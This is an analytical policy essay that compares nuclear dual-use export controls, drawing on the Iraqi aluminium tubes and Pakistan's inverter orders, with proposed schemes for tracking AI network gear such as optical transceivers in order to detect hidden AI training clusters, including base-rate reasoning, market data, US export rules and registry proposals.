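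Smuggled AI chips pose the same difficulty. A Chinese cloud company may hide its purchases because American law forbids the sale, even if it plans nothing that an AI agreement would restrict. Secrecy would be better evidence of a forbidden cluster if buyers who complied with the agreement had no reason to hide their purchases.

The exact match with the Nasser 81 deserved much more weight than the secrecy. Suppose an analyst first thought rockets and centrifuges equally likely, then judged that a rocket order was 20 times likelier than a centrifuge order to have exactly these dimensions. The probability of centrifuges would fall from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

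CIA analysts replied that the rockets were a cover story. Nuclear buyers do invent cover stories, so this was reasonable to examine. But Iraq would have had to accept poor rotors for a disguise that was itself forbidden. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's earlier enrichment work, told investigators after the war that the disguise would have been little use because Iraq had trouble importing anything. The WMD Commission complained that analysts counted evidence for rockets as further proof of deception, so no fact could have changed their minds.

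### Alarms and the base rate

In the Iraq case, analysts were arguing about one order from a country they had studied for years. A tracking scheme for network gear would start with many orders from companies that investigators mostly know little about. How strongly an alarm suggests a hidden programme then depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all orders of a given kind that come from such a programme.

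Suppose, using invented figures, that five of 1,000 orders come from hidden programmes. Investigators have a rule that flags 80 per cent of orders from hidden programmes and 5 per cent of ordinary orders, which would be a good rule by the standards of the tubes affair. The rule flags four of the five orders from hidden programmes and about 50 of the 995 ordinary orders. Only four of the 54 flagged orders, or about 7.4 per cent, come from hidden programmes.

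Now suppose the same five orders are among 100,000. The rule still flags four of them, but it also flags about 5,000 ordinary orders, so the share of flags that are correct drops to about 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,250. The rule detects a hidden programme as well as before, but there are far more ordinary orders for it to flag by mistake.

Investigators could get back to 7.4 per cent in two ways. They could improve the rule until it flagged only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary orders, a hundredth of the original rate, while still catching the same hidden ones. Or they could wait for a second, independent sign that was 100 times as likely to appear in a hidden order as in an ordinary one. The last row of the table assumes that such a sign appears in half of hidden orders and 0.5 per cent of ordinary ones.

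| Invented case, with five hidden orders | Hidden orders flagged | Ordinary orders flagged | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 orders | 4 | about 50 | 7.4% |
| 100,000 orders | 4 | about 5,000 | 0.08% |
| 100,000 orders, false-alarm rate cut to 0.05% | 4 | about 50 | 7.4% |
| 100,000 orders, second sign also required | 2 | about 25 | 7.4% |

Requiring the second sign makes investigators miss three of the five hidden orders instead of one. A stricter rule usually misses more hidden orders, because the features that make innocent orders look suspicious are often the same ones that reveal hidden orders.

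Whether 7.4 per cent is good enough depends on what a government does with a flag. If each flag takes an investigator two days to check, 54 flags are about half a year's work for one person, which is little effort for finding four hidden orders. The 5,000 flags would occupy about 45 people for a year. Even 7.4 per cent is far too low to justify an accusation, let alone force. In the tubes case, the Australian supplier said Chinese officials had told his partners that the United States was prepared to do whatever was necessary to stop the shipment.

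Knowing which country to suspect can substitute for the second sign. If all five hidden orders come from one suspected country that places 1,000 of the 100,000 orders, the figures in the first row apply again when investigators examine only that country's orders. British officials gained a similar advantage between 1975 and 1978, when they came to see Pakistan as a country that might want a bomb. The advantage disappears if the suspected country's buyers order through companies in other countries.

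### What silence shows

American intelligence agencies twice misread a lack of evidence of nuclear weapons work in Iraq, in opposite ways. In November 1990 they had detected no coordinated weapons programme, so they judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer. By 2002 analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake, and the CIA attributed how little evidence it had of a new programme partly to Iraq's skill at hiding one.

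Another invented example shows how much the absence of an alarm should lower suspicion. A country has a 10 per cent chance of running a hidden programme, and tracking catches 80 per cent of programmes and, for now, raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a programme, and tracking would miss 20 of them. It would also raise no alarm in the 900 cases without a programme. A government that receives no alarm can therefore lower its estimate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent (20 in 920).

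If tracking catches only 20 per cent of programmes, 80 of the 100 go unnoticed. Finding nothing then lowers the estimate only to about 8 per cent (80 in 980), so the government learns very little.

Suppose instead that Iraq, or any other country, could hide every programme perfectly. All 100 would go unnoticed and the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. Skilled concealment can make a lack of evidence uninformative, but it can't make it a reason to raise the estimate, because there would also be no evidence if the country had no programme. Analysts in 2002 were entitled to say that the lack of evidence didn't reassure them, but not to count it in favour of a programme.

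The catch rate in this calculation is the share of programmes that tracking finds, which may differ greatly from the share of orders that a rule flags. If a programme places three orders that investigators can see, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being flagged, the programme has a less than 1 per cent chance of escaping. But if only a quarter of programmes place visible orders, tracking can catch at most a quarter of all programmes, however good the rule is.

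How much an absence of suspicious orders proves depends mostly on whether builders must buy from outside suppliers. The nuclear record gives no usable estimate of how often they must, because nobody knows how many programmes stayed hidden. Governments could partly test a reporting scheme for network gear by placing orders under false names and counting how many sellers reported them. This would show how well the scheme handled orders that reached sellers, but not how many builders avoided the market.

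False alarms also make it rare for a country to have no flags at all. If a rule flags 5 per cent of ordinary orders, a country that places 100 of them has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a flag. In practice, "no alarm" would have to mean that investigators had checked every flag and accepted the explanation. The value of that result as evidence would then depend on how easily a builder could fool the investigators with a false customer.

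### When several signs are better than one

Intelligence analysts may object that they look for patterns across orders rather than judge each order alone, and that a pattern can reveal far more than any single order. An enrichment plant needs frequency converters, rotor material, bearings and suitable pumps, and few other buyers want all of them.

The arithmetic supports this objection, provided the signs are independent among innocent buyers. Suppose five of 100,000 buyers belong to hidden programmes. Each of three parts is ordered by 80 per cent of the hidden buyers and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones, and in either group, buying one part doesn't make a buyer more likely to buy another. On average, about 12 or 13 ordinary buyers will order all three parts, along with two or three hidden ones. About 17 per cent of the buyers who order all three are therefore hidden, compared with 0.08 per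 cent of those who order a given part.

But suppose the three parts have an ordinary use together, so that half the innocent buyers of the first part also want the second, and half of those want the third. Then about 1,250 innocent buyers fit the pattern and only 0.2 per cent of the matches are hidden, so investigators learn little from the two extra signs.

Network gear looks much more like this second case. Every lawful operator of a large AI cluster buys accelerators, switches, transceivers and cables. Buying the full set shows that somebody is building a cluster, but declared and hidden clusters need the same parts. Investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a delivery address missing from the list of declared sites.

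The absence of related orders can also be informative. The CIA estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 centrifuges with these rotors to make two bombs a year. Albright points out that so many machines would also require 25,000 upper bearings, 25,000 lower bearings, 25,000 casings and 50,000 end caps. Iraq had been fairly careless about the tubes. The Australian supplier even said his staff had found the request on an aluminium-industry website. If Iraq had been ordering the other parts as carelessly, some of those orders would likely have come to light, so their absence was useful evidence.

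Several weak signs can look impressive together even if each has an innocent explanation. Iraq had tried to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which a centrifuge plant could use. The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge explanation of the tubes but still accepted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, citing these attempted purchases, the regrouping of nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission judged each of these to be weak evidence. Intelligence reports had linked the magnet purchases to missiles, and the IAEA traced magnets that Iraq had already acquired to missile guidance, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones.

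The uranium evidence also had a common source. The claim that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium rested mainly on three reports from a foreign intelligence service, and all three turned out to depend on forged documents. The IAEA identified the forgeries from wrong titles, misspelled words and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday.

Suppose an analyst had started with a 10 per cent chance that a deal existed and thought each report was ten times as likely if it did as if it didn't. Three independent reports would have raised the chance to about 99 per cent, but three versions of one document should have counted as a single report, raising it to about 53 per cent. Even that assumes the document was as reliable as it looked.

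Shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared documents. CIA analysts became more confident about the tubes when the Army's specialists said the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. This seemed like an independent check, but the two Army analysts responsible later said they hadn't known the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, which was the most important fact.

More surveillance can also make activity appear to increase. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 to 2002. Analysts who didn't know how much the coverage had grown saw more movement at ammunition depots and took it for a real increase. Reports of suspicious orders could be misread in the same way during a tracking scheme's first years, as more sellers joined and learned what to report.

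Export licensing also creates a risk of counting the same evidence more than once. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, officials should consider whether a buyer has been involved in secret purchasing and whether a government has refused it before. If one government refuses a company on a doubtful tip and four others refuse it because they saw the first refusal notice, the company has five refusals on its record, all based on the same tip. An office that combined such records would need to know the reason for each refusal and the source of the information.

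## Makers, buyers and uses of AI network gear

The false-alarm examples used invented numbers, but market researchers publish real figures for network gear, mostly for optical transceivers. These figures bear on three of the five premises: necessity, outside supply and rarity. The comparison has no matching sales figures for high-frequency converters and relies on control lists, official files and court cases.

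### Twenty million modules a quarter

Manufacturers shipped nearly 20 million data-centre transceivers in the first quarter of 2026, and shipments of modules that carry 400 Gb/s or more had risen by 145 per cent in a year, according to figures from the research firm Cignal AI in Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market*. Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) valued the market for AI transceivers at $16.5 billion in 2025.

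A hidden cluster's order would be tiny beside those totals. The 2,048-accelerator network described earlier needs 4,096 transceivers if only the links between its switches are fibre. At the same rate, 16,000 accelerators, about the number Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, would need 32,000 transceivers. The world's factories ship that many in about three and a half hours. Investigators would have to look at individual customers, because nobody could spot such a purchase in total sales.

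The largest orders come from a few buyers. Cignal AI estimates that US hyperscalers account for over 60 per cent of the business of Innolight, a Chinese company and the biggest maker of these modules. Investigators could identify such customers and follow their building plans. But Innolight's sales of data-centre components came to $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its other customers may have spent as much as $1 billion in those three months. Smaller AI cloud companies, telephone companies and ordinary businesses all use these modules. In a market whose revenue doubled in a year, a big order from an unfamiliar data-centre operator is not especially unusual.

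A well-known buyer could also provide cover for a hidden cluster. Some data centres need millions of transceivers, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Suppose an operator orders two million and keeps 2 per cent as spares. Those 40,000 spares would be more than enough for a hidden cluster of 16,000 accelerators, and no supplier would have received an unusual order. Pakistan's buyers went through Weargate, a firm that manufactured nothing, whereas a working data-centre company has an obvious reason to buy network gear. A hidden cluster may need only tens of thousands of modules, and orders of that size, unlike orders for millions, are probably too common to meet the rarity premise.

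### Chinese makers and Malaysian deliveries

Chinese companies make most of the world's transceivers. Estimates of their share differ, partly because researchers measure different things. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimates that Chinese makers supply nearly two-thirds of units worldwide. Cignal AI gives suppliers headquartered in China about 60 per cent of revenue from data-centre optical components. TrendForce puts the Chinese share of manufacturing capacity at 56 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing the research firm LightCounting, reports that Chinese companies have a combined market share of over 60 per cent and hold seven of the top ten places.

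Counterpoint estimates that Innolight has about 27 per cent of transceiver revenue. Cignal AI, which counts a broader range of data-centre optical components, puts Innolight's share at 34 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, up from 25 per cent a year earlier.

It is much harder to tell where the modules go. In June 2026 China exported $61.6 million worth of transceivers to the United States, 8.7 per cent of its worldwide total, according to The Business Times' *US ban on Chinese AI components unlikely to dent export engine* (2026). Malaysia received $260 million worth, about 37 per cent. The United States had been the biggest destination until its direct imports fell sharply in 2025.

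These customs figures are far too small to account for what American companies buy. If US hyperscalers provide over 60 per cent of Innolight's quarterly revenue of $2.6 billion, they spend more than $500 million a month with that one company. That is about eight times what all Chinese makers shipped directly to the United States in June. The two figures cover different months and may define the product differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. Innolight and other Chinese makers have been adding factories in Thailand and Indonesia, whose shipments would not count as Chinese exports. American companies can also take delivery at data centres they run in other countries.

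A customs record for modules sent to Malaysia does not show whether they stayed in one of the country's many new data centres or moved on, as some of the smuggled AI servers allegedly did. The maker's name may not help much either. Innolight sells outside China under a newer brand, TeraHop, and Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module with American chips and lasers, assembled in Malaysia, would count as Chinese. Another company could also put its own label on an Innolight module. A tracking scheme would need the makers' delivery records as well as customs declarations.

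### The draft US import ban

In August 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. According to the report, the ban is meant to prevent Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at American data centres. It is unrelated to hidden clusters, but the dispute over it reveals a good deal about who could monitor whose purchases.

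The FCC would probably use its Covered List, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) expected. The list names equipment that the agency considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need the agency's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models authorised before a listing can still be imported, but a new model or variant needs fresh authorisation. This is why the draft concerns "new models". Three of Reuters' sources said the agency would bar all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers.

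The FCC had already used this method against foreign drones, consumer routers, advanced robots and power inverters. These inverters feed the electricity grid and are different from the ones that drive centrifuge motors. The categories listed in The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) on 10 November did not include transceivers. On 18 November, AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the administration planned to go ahead with the measure but could still shelve it.

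The security risk from transceivers is disputed. Cignal AI says there is no real risk because a transceiver only converts signals, stores nothing and has no outside management connection. Quinn, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk who studied semiconductor physics, accepts that a tampered transceiver could disrupt service but considers the spying claims unfounded. Data-centre operators normally encrypt traffic before it reaches the transceiver.

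American technology companies object to the ban mainly because they can't quickly replace Chinese suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cisco met White House officials, and executives told the officials that firms could need up to a decade to comply. The companies had an interest in making the ban sound costly, but market data partly support them. Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker, earned $81 million in revenue from data-centre components in the first quarter of 2026, about 3 per cent of Innolight's. Coherent and Lumentum, two larger American companies, were already running at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

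Counterpoint analyst Neil Shah also expected higher costs for US cloud companies and said their AI chips would sit idle more often (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). The administration has considered softening the effect by barring only modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second. Makers don't expect to produce these in quantity until 2028, so American factories would have time to expand.

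Chinese module makers also depend on foreign suppliers and customers. Most high-end lasers for these modules come from outside China, and Yole Group, a research firm, describes the United States as the leader in switch chips and in the signal processors inside transceivers. Innolight earns 90 per cent of its revenue outside China, according to a Foundation for American Innovation report cited by Reuters. The laser makers, however, need indium phosphide, a crystal made from indium, and Tom's Hardware puts China's share of the world indium market at about 70 per cent. In their meeting with officials, the American firms warned that Beijing could respond to a ban by stopping exports of indium phosphide.

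The premise of outside supply holds only if the suspected country buys from foreign firms, as Pakistan did in 1978. China could buy every transceiver for a hidden cluster from its own manufacturers, and no other government would see an export order. The United States would currently find it hard to avoid Chinese suppliers, so Beijing might learn more about an American cluster from Innolight's books than Washington could learn about a Chinese one from Coherent's. A third country would probably have to buy from Chinese or American companies, which would put it closest to Pakistan's position.

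An import ban would weaken the premise further. American companies would move their orders to makers outside China, so Beijing would have less information about those companies, and Washington would still have no new source of information about China. The security concern behind the ban would also make it harder to agree on a scheme in which Chinese makers passed on details of American data centres.

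### Building a cluster with fewer transceivers

Industry lobbying against the ban somewhat supports the premise that AI network gear is necessary. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, said cloud companies had already bought many of the AI chips they needed, and that without transceivers those chips "literally could just sit there". But Miller was arguing against a rule his members dislike, and he was describing companies that want to build quickly at commercial scale.

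A builder trying to hide a cluster might accept an inconvenient network. Quinn explains that engineers already use copper inside racks where they can, because at current speeds an optical module draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-metre copper cable. Nvidia sells racks in which copper connects 72 accelerators. At that density, a cluster of 2,048 accelerators would still fill 29 racks, which the builder would have to connect to each other.

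The builder could use fewer links between racks and let the accelerators wait longer for data. With a quarter as many links between its two layers of switches, the earlier example would need 1,024 transceivers instead of 4,096. Training would be slower, though DeepSeek's experience suggests that good engineering can limit the loss. The necessity premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, because a cluster of thousands of accelerators needs some fast connections between racks but can use far fewer than a commercial builder would buy.

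The product may also change so much that transceivers are no longer the right thing to count. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) forecasts that switches and other equipment with optics built in beside the chip will account for tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. Huagong Tech, a Chinese manufacturer, has instead developed a 12.8-terabit module with the capacity of eight 1.6-terabit ones, so an investigator who counted modules would see one-eighth as many for the same capacity.

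Resale adds to the difficulty, because tens of millions of transceivers enter service each year at the 2026 rate of production. An agreement that began recording sales today would have no record of the modules already installed, and a country with a large data-centre industry could use them to equip a hidden cluster without ordering new ones.

### The converter and the transceiver compared

| | Converters of 600 hertz and above | Optical transceivers |
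|---|---|---|
| Units sold a year | No estimate | Nearly 20 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone |
| Makers | No count; suppliers in several countries, including Britain, Finland and Germany | Seven of the ten largest are Chinese; Innolight leads with 27 to 34 per cent of revenue, depending on the definition |
| Lawful buyers | No count; users include machine shops with fast spindles | A few hyperscalers place the largest orders; telephone companies and many other businesses also buy |
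| Product change | Same frequency threshold for more than 30 years | 800 Gb/s shipments more than tripled in a year; 3.2-terabit modules due in about 2028 |
| Substitution and resale | Two slow converters can't replace a fast one; skilled buyers can copy them or assemble them from parts | Several slow modules can replace a fast one; used modules still work and are easy to move |

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe compare dual-use technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how makers develop and produce it, how users deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and the cost of each additional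 unit.

If an observer can't tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, an agreement needs closer monitoring. That monitoring reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart, but nuclear plants are separate from most other industry, so governments could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Of the 24 weapons technologies they studied, states failed to reach agreements on almost every one in that zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

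Frequency converters and transceivers are not weapons, so this scheme fits them only loosely. For an AI agreement, it also has to distinguish forbidden from permitted use instead of military from civilian use.

A converter on its own is hard to classify because the same model can drive a grinding spindle or a centrifuge motor, and a buyer can move it from one to the other. Its use is easy to identify once it is installed, since a grinding machine looks nothing like a cascade of rotors in vacuum casings. Its integration is also fairly low, since few ordinary machines need 600 hertz. Such converters can be expensive. Pakistan's order through Weargate came to more than £100,000 per large inverter. The converter is therefore close to nuclear technology as a whole, but somewhat easier to distinguish once an inspector can see it at work.

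The transceiver belongs in the dead zone on both dimensions, because it scores low on all four tests of distinguishability and is highly integrated into the civilian economy. A module bound for a hidden cluster comes off the same production line as any other, looks identical, plugs into the same kind of switch and needs no conversion. Dividing Cignal AI's figure for component revenue by the number of modules shipped gives a rough average price of no more than about $400, and buyers range from hyperscalers to telephone companies. An inspector tracing modules through a data centre would be working among machines that hold other companies' data.

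An agreement is still possible. Vaynman and Volpe treat technology as one influence among several, and the disclosure risks they describe come mostly from letting inspectors into sensitive places. Collecting sales records from a factory is less intrusive than entering a customer's data centre, although competitors would still learn from the records how fast each company was building.

### The same work in a declared cluster and a hidden one

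Many of the nuclear checks were possible because a converter bought for enrichment does a different job from one bought for a machine tool. An official could ask what machine the converter would drive, check whether its specifications suited that machine, and visit the factory to see whether the machine was there. Pervez's steel and Iraq's tubes also had two possible uses, which someone with technical knowledge could compare.

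A transceiver does the same job in a declared cluster as in a hidden one, carrying data between switches or accelerators. A buyer planning a hidden cluster could therefore tell the supplier truthfully that the modules were for training AI models. The quantity would suit the stated number of accelerators, the speed would suit the switches, and the company could be a real data-centre operator. The buyer would need to lie only about the address or about whether the site had been declared, so the order could pass the nuclear guidelines' checks on the stated use and the buyer.

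Examining the module afterwards wouldn't help much either. Quinn points out that a transceiver can't read or store the data passing through it. An inspector who found one in a warehouse could perhaps learn who made it, but not whether it had ever carried traffic for a forbidden training run.

A centrifuge frequency converter does the same work in a declared enrichment plant as in a secret one, but few countries have declared plants, and investigators can know about all of them. Most of the innocent orders that confused officials came from other industries, for use with other machines. By contrast, lawful AI clusters are a large and growing part of the ordinary market for transceivers, so the innocent orders that look most like a hidden cluster's are also among the most common.

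Useful questions about a transceiver order therefore concern the site and the owner. An order for 32,000 modules would stand out if the buyer had declared room for only 1,000 accelerators, but investigators could notice this only if they had a reliable list of declared sites and knew where the modules had gone. The British found the 1978 inverter order suspicious without either kind of information.

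### Where the supply chain is narrow

Network gear is in one respect easier to track than most goods on the nuclear list. Nuclear buyers could spread their orders among many small firms, whereas the ten largest transceiver vendors probably supply most of the market, so a tracking scheme could cover most new modules by getting records from those ten. Even fewer companies are likely to make the fastest products. According to Counterpoint, Innolight leads in 800 Gb/s modules and early 1.6-terabit ones for North American cloud companies, and Cignal AI expects it to be a leading maker of 3.2-terabit modules.

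If those companies' governments took part, sellers would also be easier to supervise than the scattered firms that supplied Khan. A hyperscaler that ordered far more than its building plans required would have to explain the order to suppliers that already know its designs well. This scrutiny would not catch a buyer who stayed within a normal margin for spares, but it would make very large hidden clusters harder to supply from new production.

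The components inside the modules might give foreign governments information about China that the finished modules don't. Chinese companies had 16 per cent of the world's capacity for two important types of laser in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so Chinese module makers must buy many of these lasers abroad. The signal processors come largely from American companies. Records of these sales could give a rough upper limit on how many fast modules Chinese factories were able to assemble, but they would not show where the finished modules went, because the buyers are module factories rather than data centres.

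That limit would need regular correction. Some newer modules share one laser among several channels, so the same number of imported lasers allows more modules. Chinese companies are also expected to have almost 28 per cent of laser capacity by 2028. Foreign sales records would then cover a smaller share of the lasers Chinese module makers use, and a Chinese builder would have less need to buy abroad.

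## Ways of tracking the trade, from licence refusals to complete accounts

Sales records can reveal a hidden cluster only if somebody collects them, compares them and acts in time. Governments have tried four arrangements for nuclear goods. They license exports and tell one another about refusals. They report certain exports to the IAEA. They have used the UN Security Council to make a distrusted country buy through an approved channel. They also account for every item of nuclear material under safeguards. Governments could copy any of these arrangements for network gear, but the costs differ greatly. Only complete accounts would spare investigators from judging which orders look suspicious.

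### Licences and refusal notices

A member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that refuses a licence can warn the other 47 and expect them to consult it, but it can't veto their sales.

Suppose a buyer needs 32,000 transceivers for a hidden cluster and orders 4,000 from each of eight sellers, two in each of four countries. Each country's licensing office sees orders for 8,000 transceivers, finds them plausible and approves them. Because no office has refused a licence, there is no refusal notice to share, and no government learns the total. If the buyer had used the same name everywhere, a single refusal would help a lot, because the other three governments would then have to ask about it.

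The Nuclear Suppliers Group has shared export approvals in one case. When it opened nuclear trade with India in 2008, its members agreed to report the transfers to India that they approved, and the group says they have done so at every regular meeting since. The reports cover only goods on the Trigger List, but they suggest that suppliers can share information about lawful sales when they have a reason to.

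The catch-all control of 2004 would help with separability. An official who suspected a hidden cluster could demand a licence for 200 Gb/s modules as easily as for 800 Gb/s ones, so the buyer would gain nothing by choosing slower equipment. But the control only works if someone is already suspicious, and members share less information about these cases because the procedure for refusal notices covers listed goods, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourages its members to share catch-all denials.

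A similar group for network gear would need few staff. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the nuclear group's documents and keeps its records, Germany hosts its website, and members volunteer to do the rest. China, which joined the nuclear group in 2004, would have to join this one too, because Chinese companies make most of the modules. Even then, export licences would not cover what a Chinese builder buys at home, so the premise that builders rely on foreign suppliers would be as weak as before.

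Licensing would also be a heavy burden on ordinary trade. With any threshold low enough to be useful, officials would have to process a large share of all transceiver orders. The controls would cover equipment sold before they began only if somebody exported it again.

### The American rule of November 2026

The United States already controls AI hardware partly by how a data centre will use it. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power abroad instead of importing chips.

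An exporter now needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's power, or about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

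The duties continue after the sale. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters must warn the recipient that some later uses will need permission. They must also obtain the data centre's records of its checks on its own customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply these records, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

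The rule also deals with older equipment better than an ordinary export licence does. Data centres that already sold this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Installed chips can come under the rule later if the data centre changes how it uses them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule's reporting requirement is the part most relevant to pooling. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, because BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. The report lists the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore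 collect details of sales it had no reason to refuse, which would let it add up split orders. No other government has a right to the reports, and the required details don't include serial numbers.

The rule does not appear to cover ordinary network gear. It applies to advanced chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and products in related categories that reach the same performance. The law firms' summaries do not mention switches or optical transceivers, which move data and do very little of the calculation that BIS measures. Network parts built into a covered server or rack would be exported under that machine's licence.

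Networks do affect how BIS adds up computing power, though. An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting chips among several sites if those sites work as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes "linked data centers" as separate sites that networking equipment joins into a single pooled resource. Records of long-distance optical equipment could help BIS check whether two sites were linked, but the rule doesn't appear to require them. BIS will have to rely largely on what operators tell their suppliers.

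This is a common weakness in export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the earlier American chip rules assumed somebody could verify how a chip was used after its sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but provided no means of doing either. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on the location, user and use of exported chips that could start within about a year. BIS, the exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry them out. Outside auditors would be the safest choice where a seller might be helping the buyer, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

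The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed the bill, and questions whether BIS can impose everything in the rule without it.

The United States can run this scheme without China's cooperation because the best AI chips depend on American technology, but it has less power over transceivers. BIS keeps its authority over a controlled chip after a foreign company builds it into a server, and it could try to claim the same authority over Chinese transceivers that contain American signal processors. China could retaliate by withholding indium phosphide.

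### The complaint that controls deny technology

The NPT recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and developing countries have long complained that suppliers' controls keep that technology from them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that outsiders accuse it of having tried to deprive them of the benefits of nuclear technology and of imposing requirements they had no part in writing.

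The group replies that it aims to prevent the spread of weapons and so make peaceful trade easier. It says that suppliers have refused listed goods to few NPT members, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most of its members are major importers of nuclear goods, and they have to give the same assurances as anyone else when they buy from the Trigger List. The group meets in private so that its members can speak more frankly, and it publishes their decisions.

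This answers the charge of denial better than the charge of exclusion. A new member should be able to supply listed goods or have them pass through its territory, so a country that only buys them is unlikely to get a vote. The claim about refusals is also hard to check, because governments keep their refusal notices confidential. Even a complete count of refusals would leave out sales that suppliers never attempted because they expected trouble.

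The November rule gives developing countries a new example of export controls that treat buyers differently based on where they are headquartered. A Malaysian company needs a licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but an American company building one there can avoid the licence if its supplier files monthly reports. BIS can defend this by pointing to the smuggling cases, several of which involved Malaysia.

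Controls on network gear would probably cause more resentment, because hospitals, banks and telephone companies use the same equipment. Governments could avoid much of that resentment by asking sellers to report their sales without giving anyone the power to block the sales.

### Reports to an international body

The IAEA already receives export reports of this kind, but they leave out dual-use goods. After Iraq's secret programme came to light, the agency's members drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. Under it, a government reports its exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, stating what it sent, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm the details.

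The protocol's equipment list follows the Trigger List, so it omits the general-purpose converters on the Dual-Use List. Emerson's inverters, the MKS transducers and Iraq's aluminium tubes would therefore probably not have appeared in these reports.

The IAEA partly fills the gap with voluntary help. After the Khan network was exposed, it set up a small unit to analyse nuclear trade and began asking companies, through their governments, to pass on suspicious enquiries. This can produce information that no customs office has, because a seller that turns a buyer away exports nothing but may still know the part, the quantity and the buyer's stated name. However, the IAEA hears mostly from careful firms in cooperative countries, and a buyer like Khan can look for sellers that are less careful or based elsewhere.

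Some AI proposals would make reporting compulsory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry to which chip makers and their suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. An internationally coordinated body would run it. Governments would use the registry to spot suspicious activity and enforce other rules, but the registry itself would not approve or block exports.

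The same registry could take reports from the ten or so transceiver makers that probably supply most of the market. If each report gave the buyer and the delivery site, staff could add up the eight orders of 4,000 modules each and see a total of 32,000, even if the buyer had placed them with different makers. The buyer could still hide the total by using a different name and address for each order. Staff could also compare the total with the number of accelerators the buyer had declared at each site. This would fix the pooling problem and ease the rarity problem, because investigators could compare an order with the buyer's own needs instead of with everyone else's orders.

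China's participation would be essential. The registry's main advantage over export licences would be that it covered domestic sales as well as exports, so China's government would have to let companies such as Innolight report both. Other countries would still need a way to check that the reports were complete, and governments that host data centres could do part of the checking. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A similar rule for network gear would make it possible to compare buyers' figures with sellers'.

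Honest buyers would not have to wait for permission under the registry, so the burden on trade would be mostly paperwork and lost secrecy. The registry would omit modules sold before it opened unless their owners declared them.

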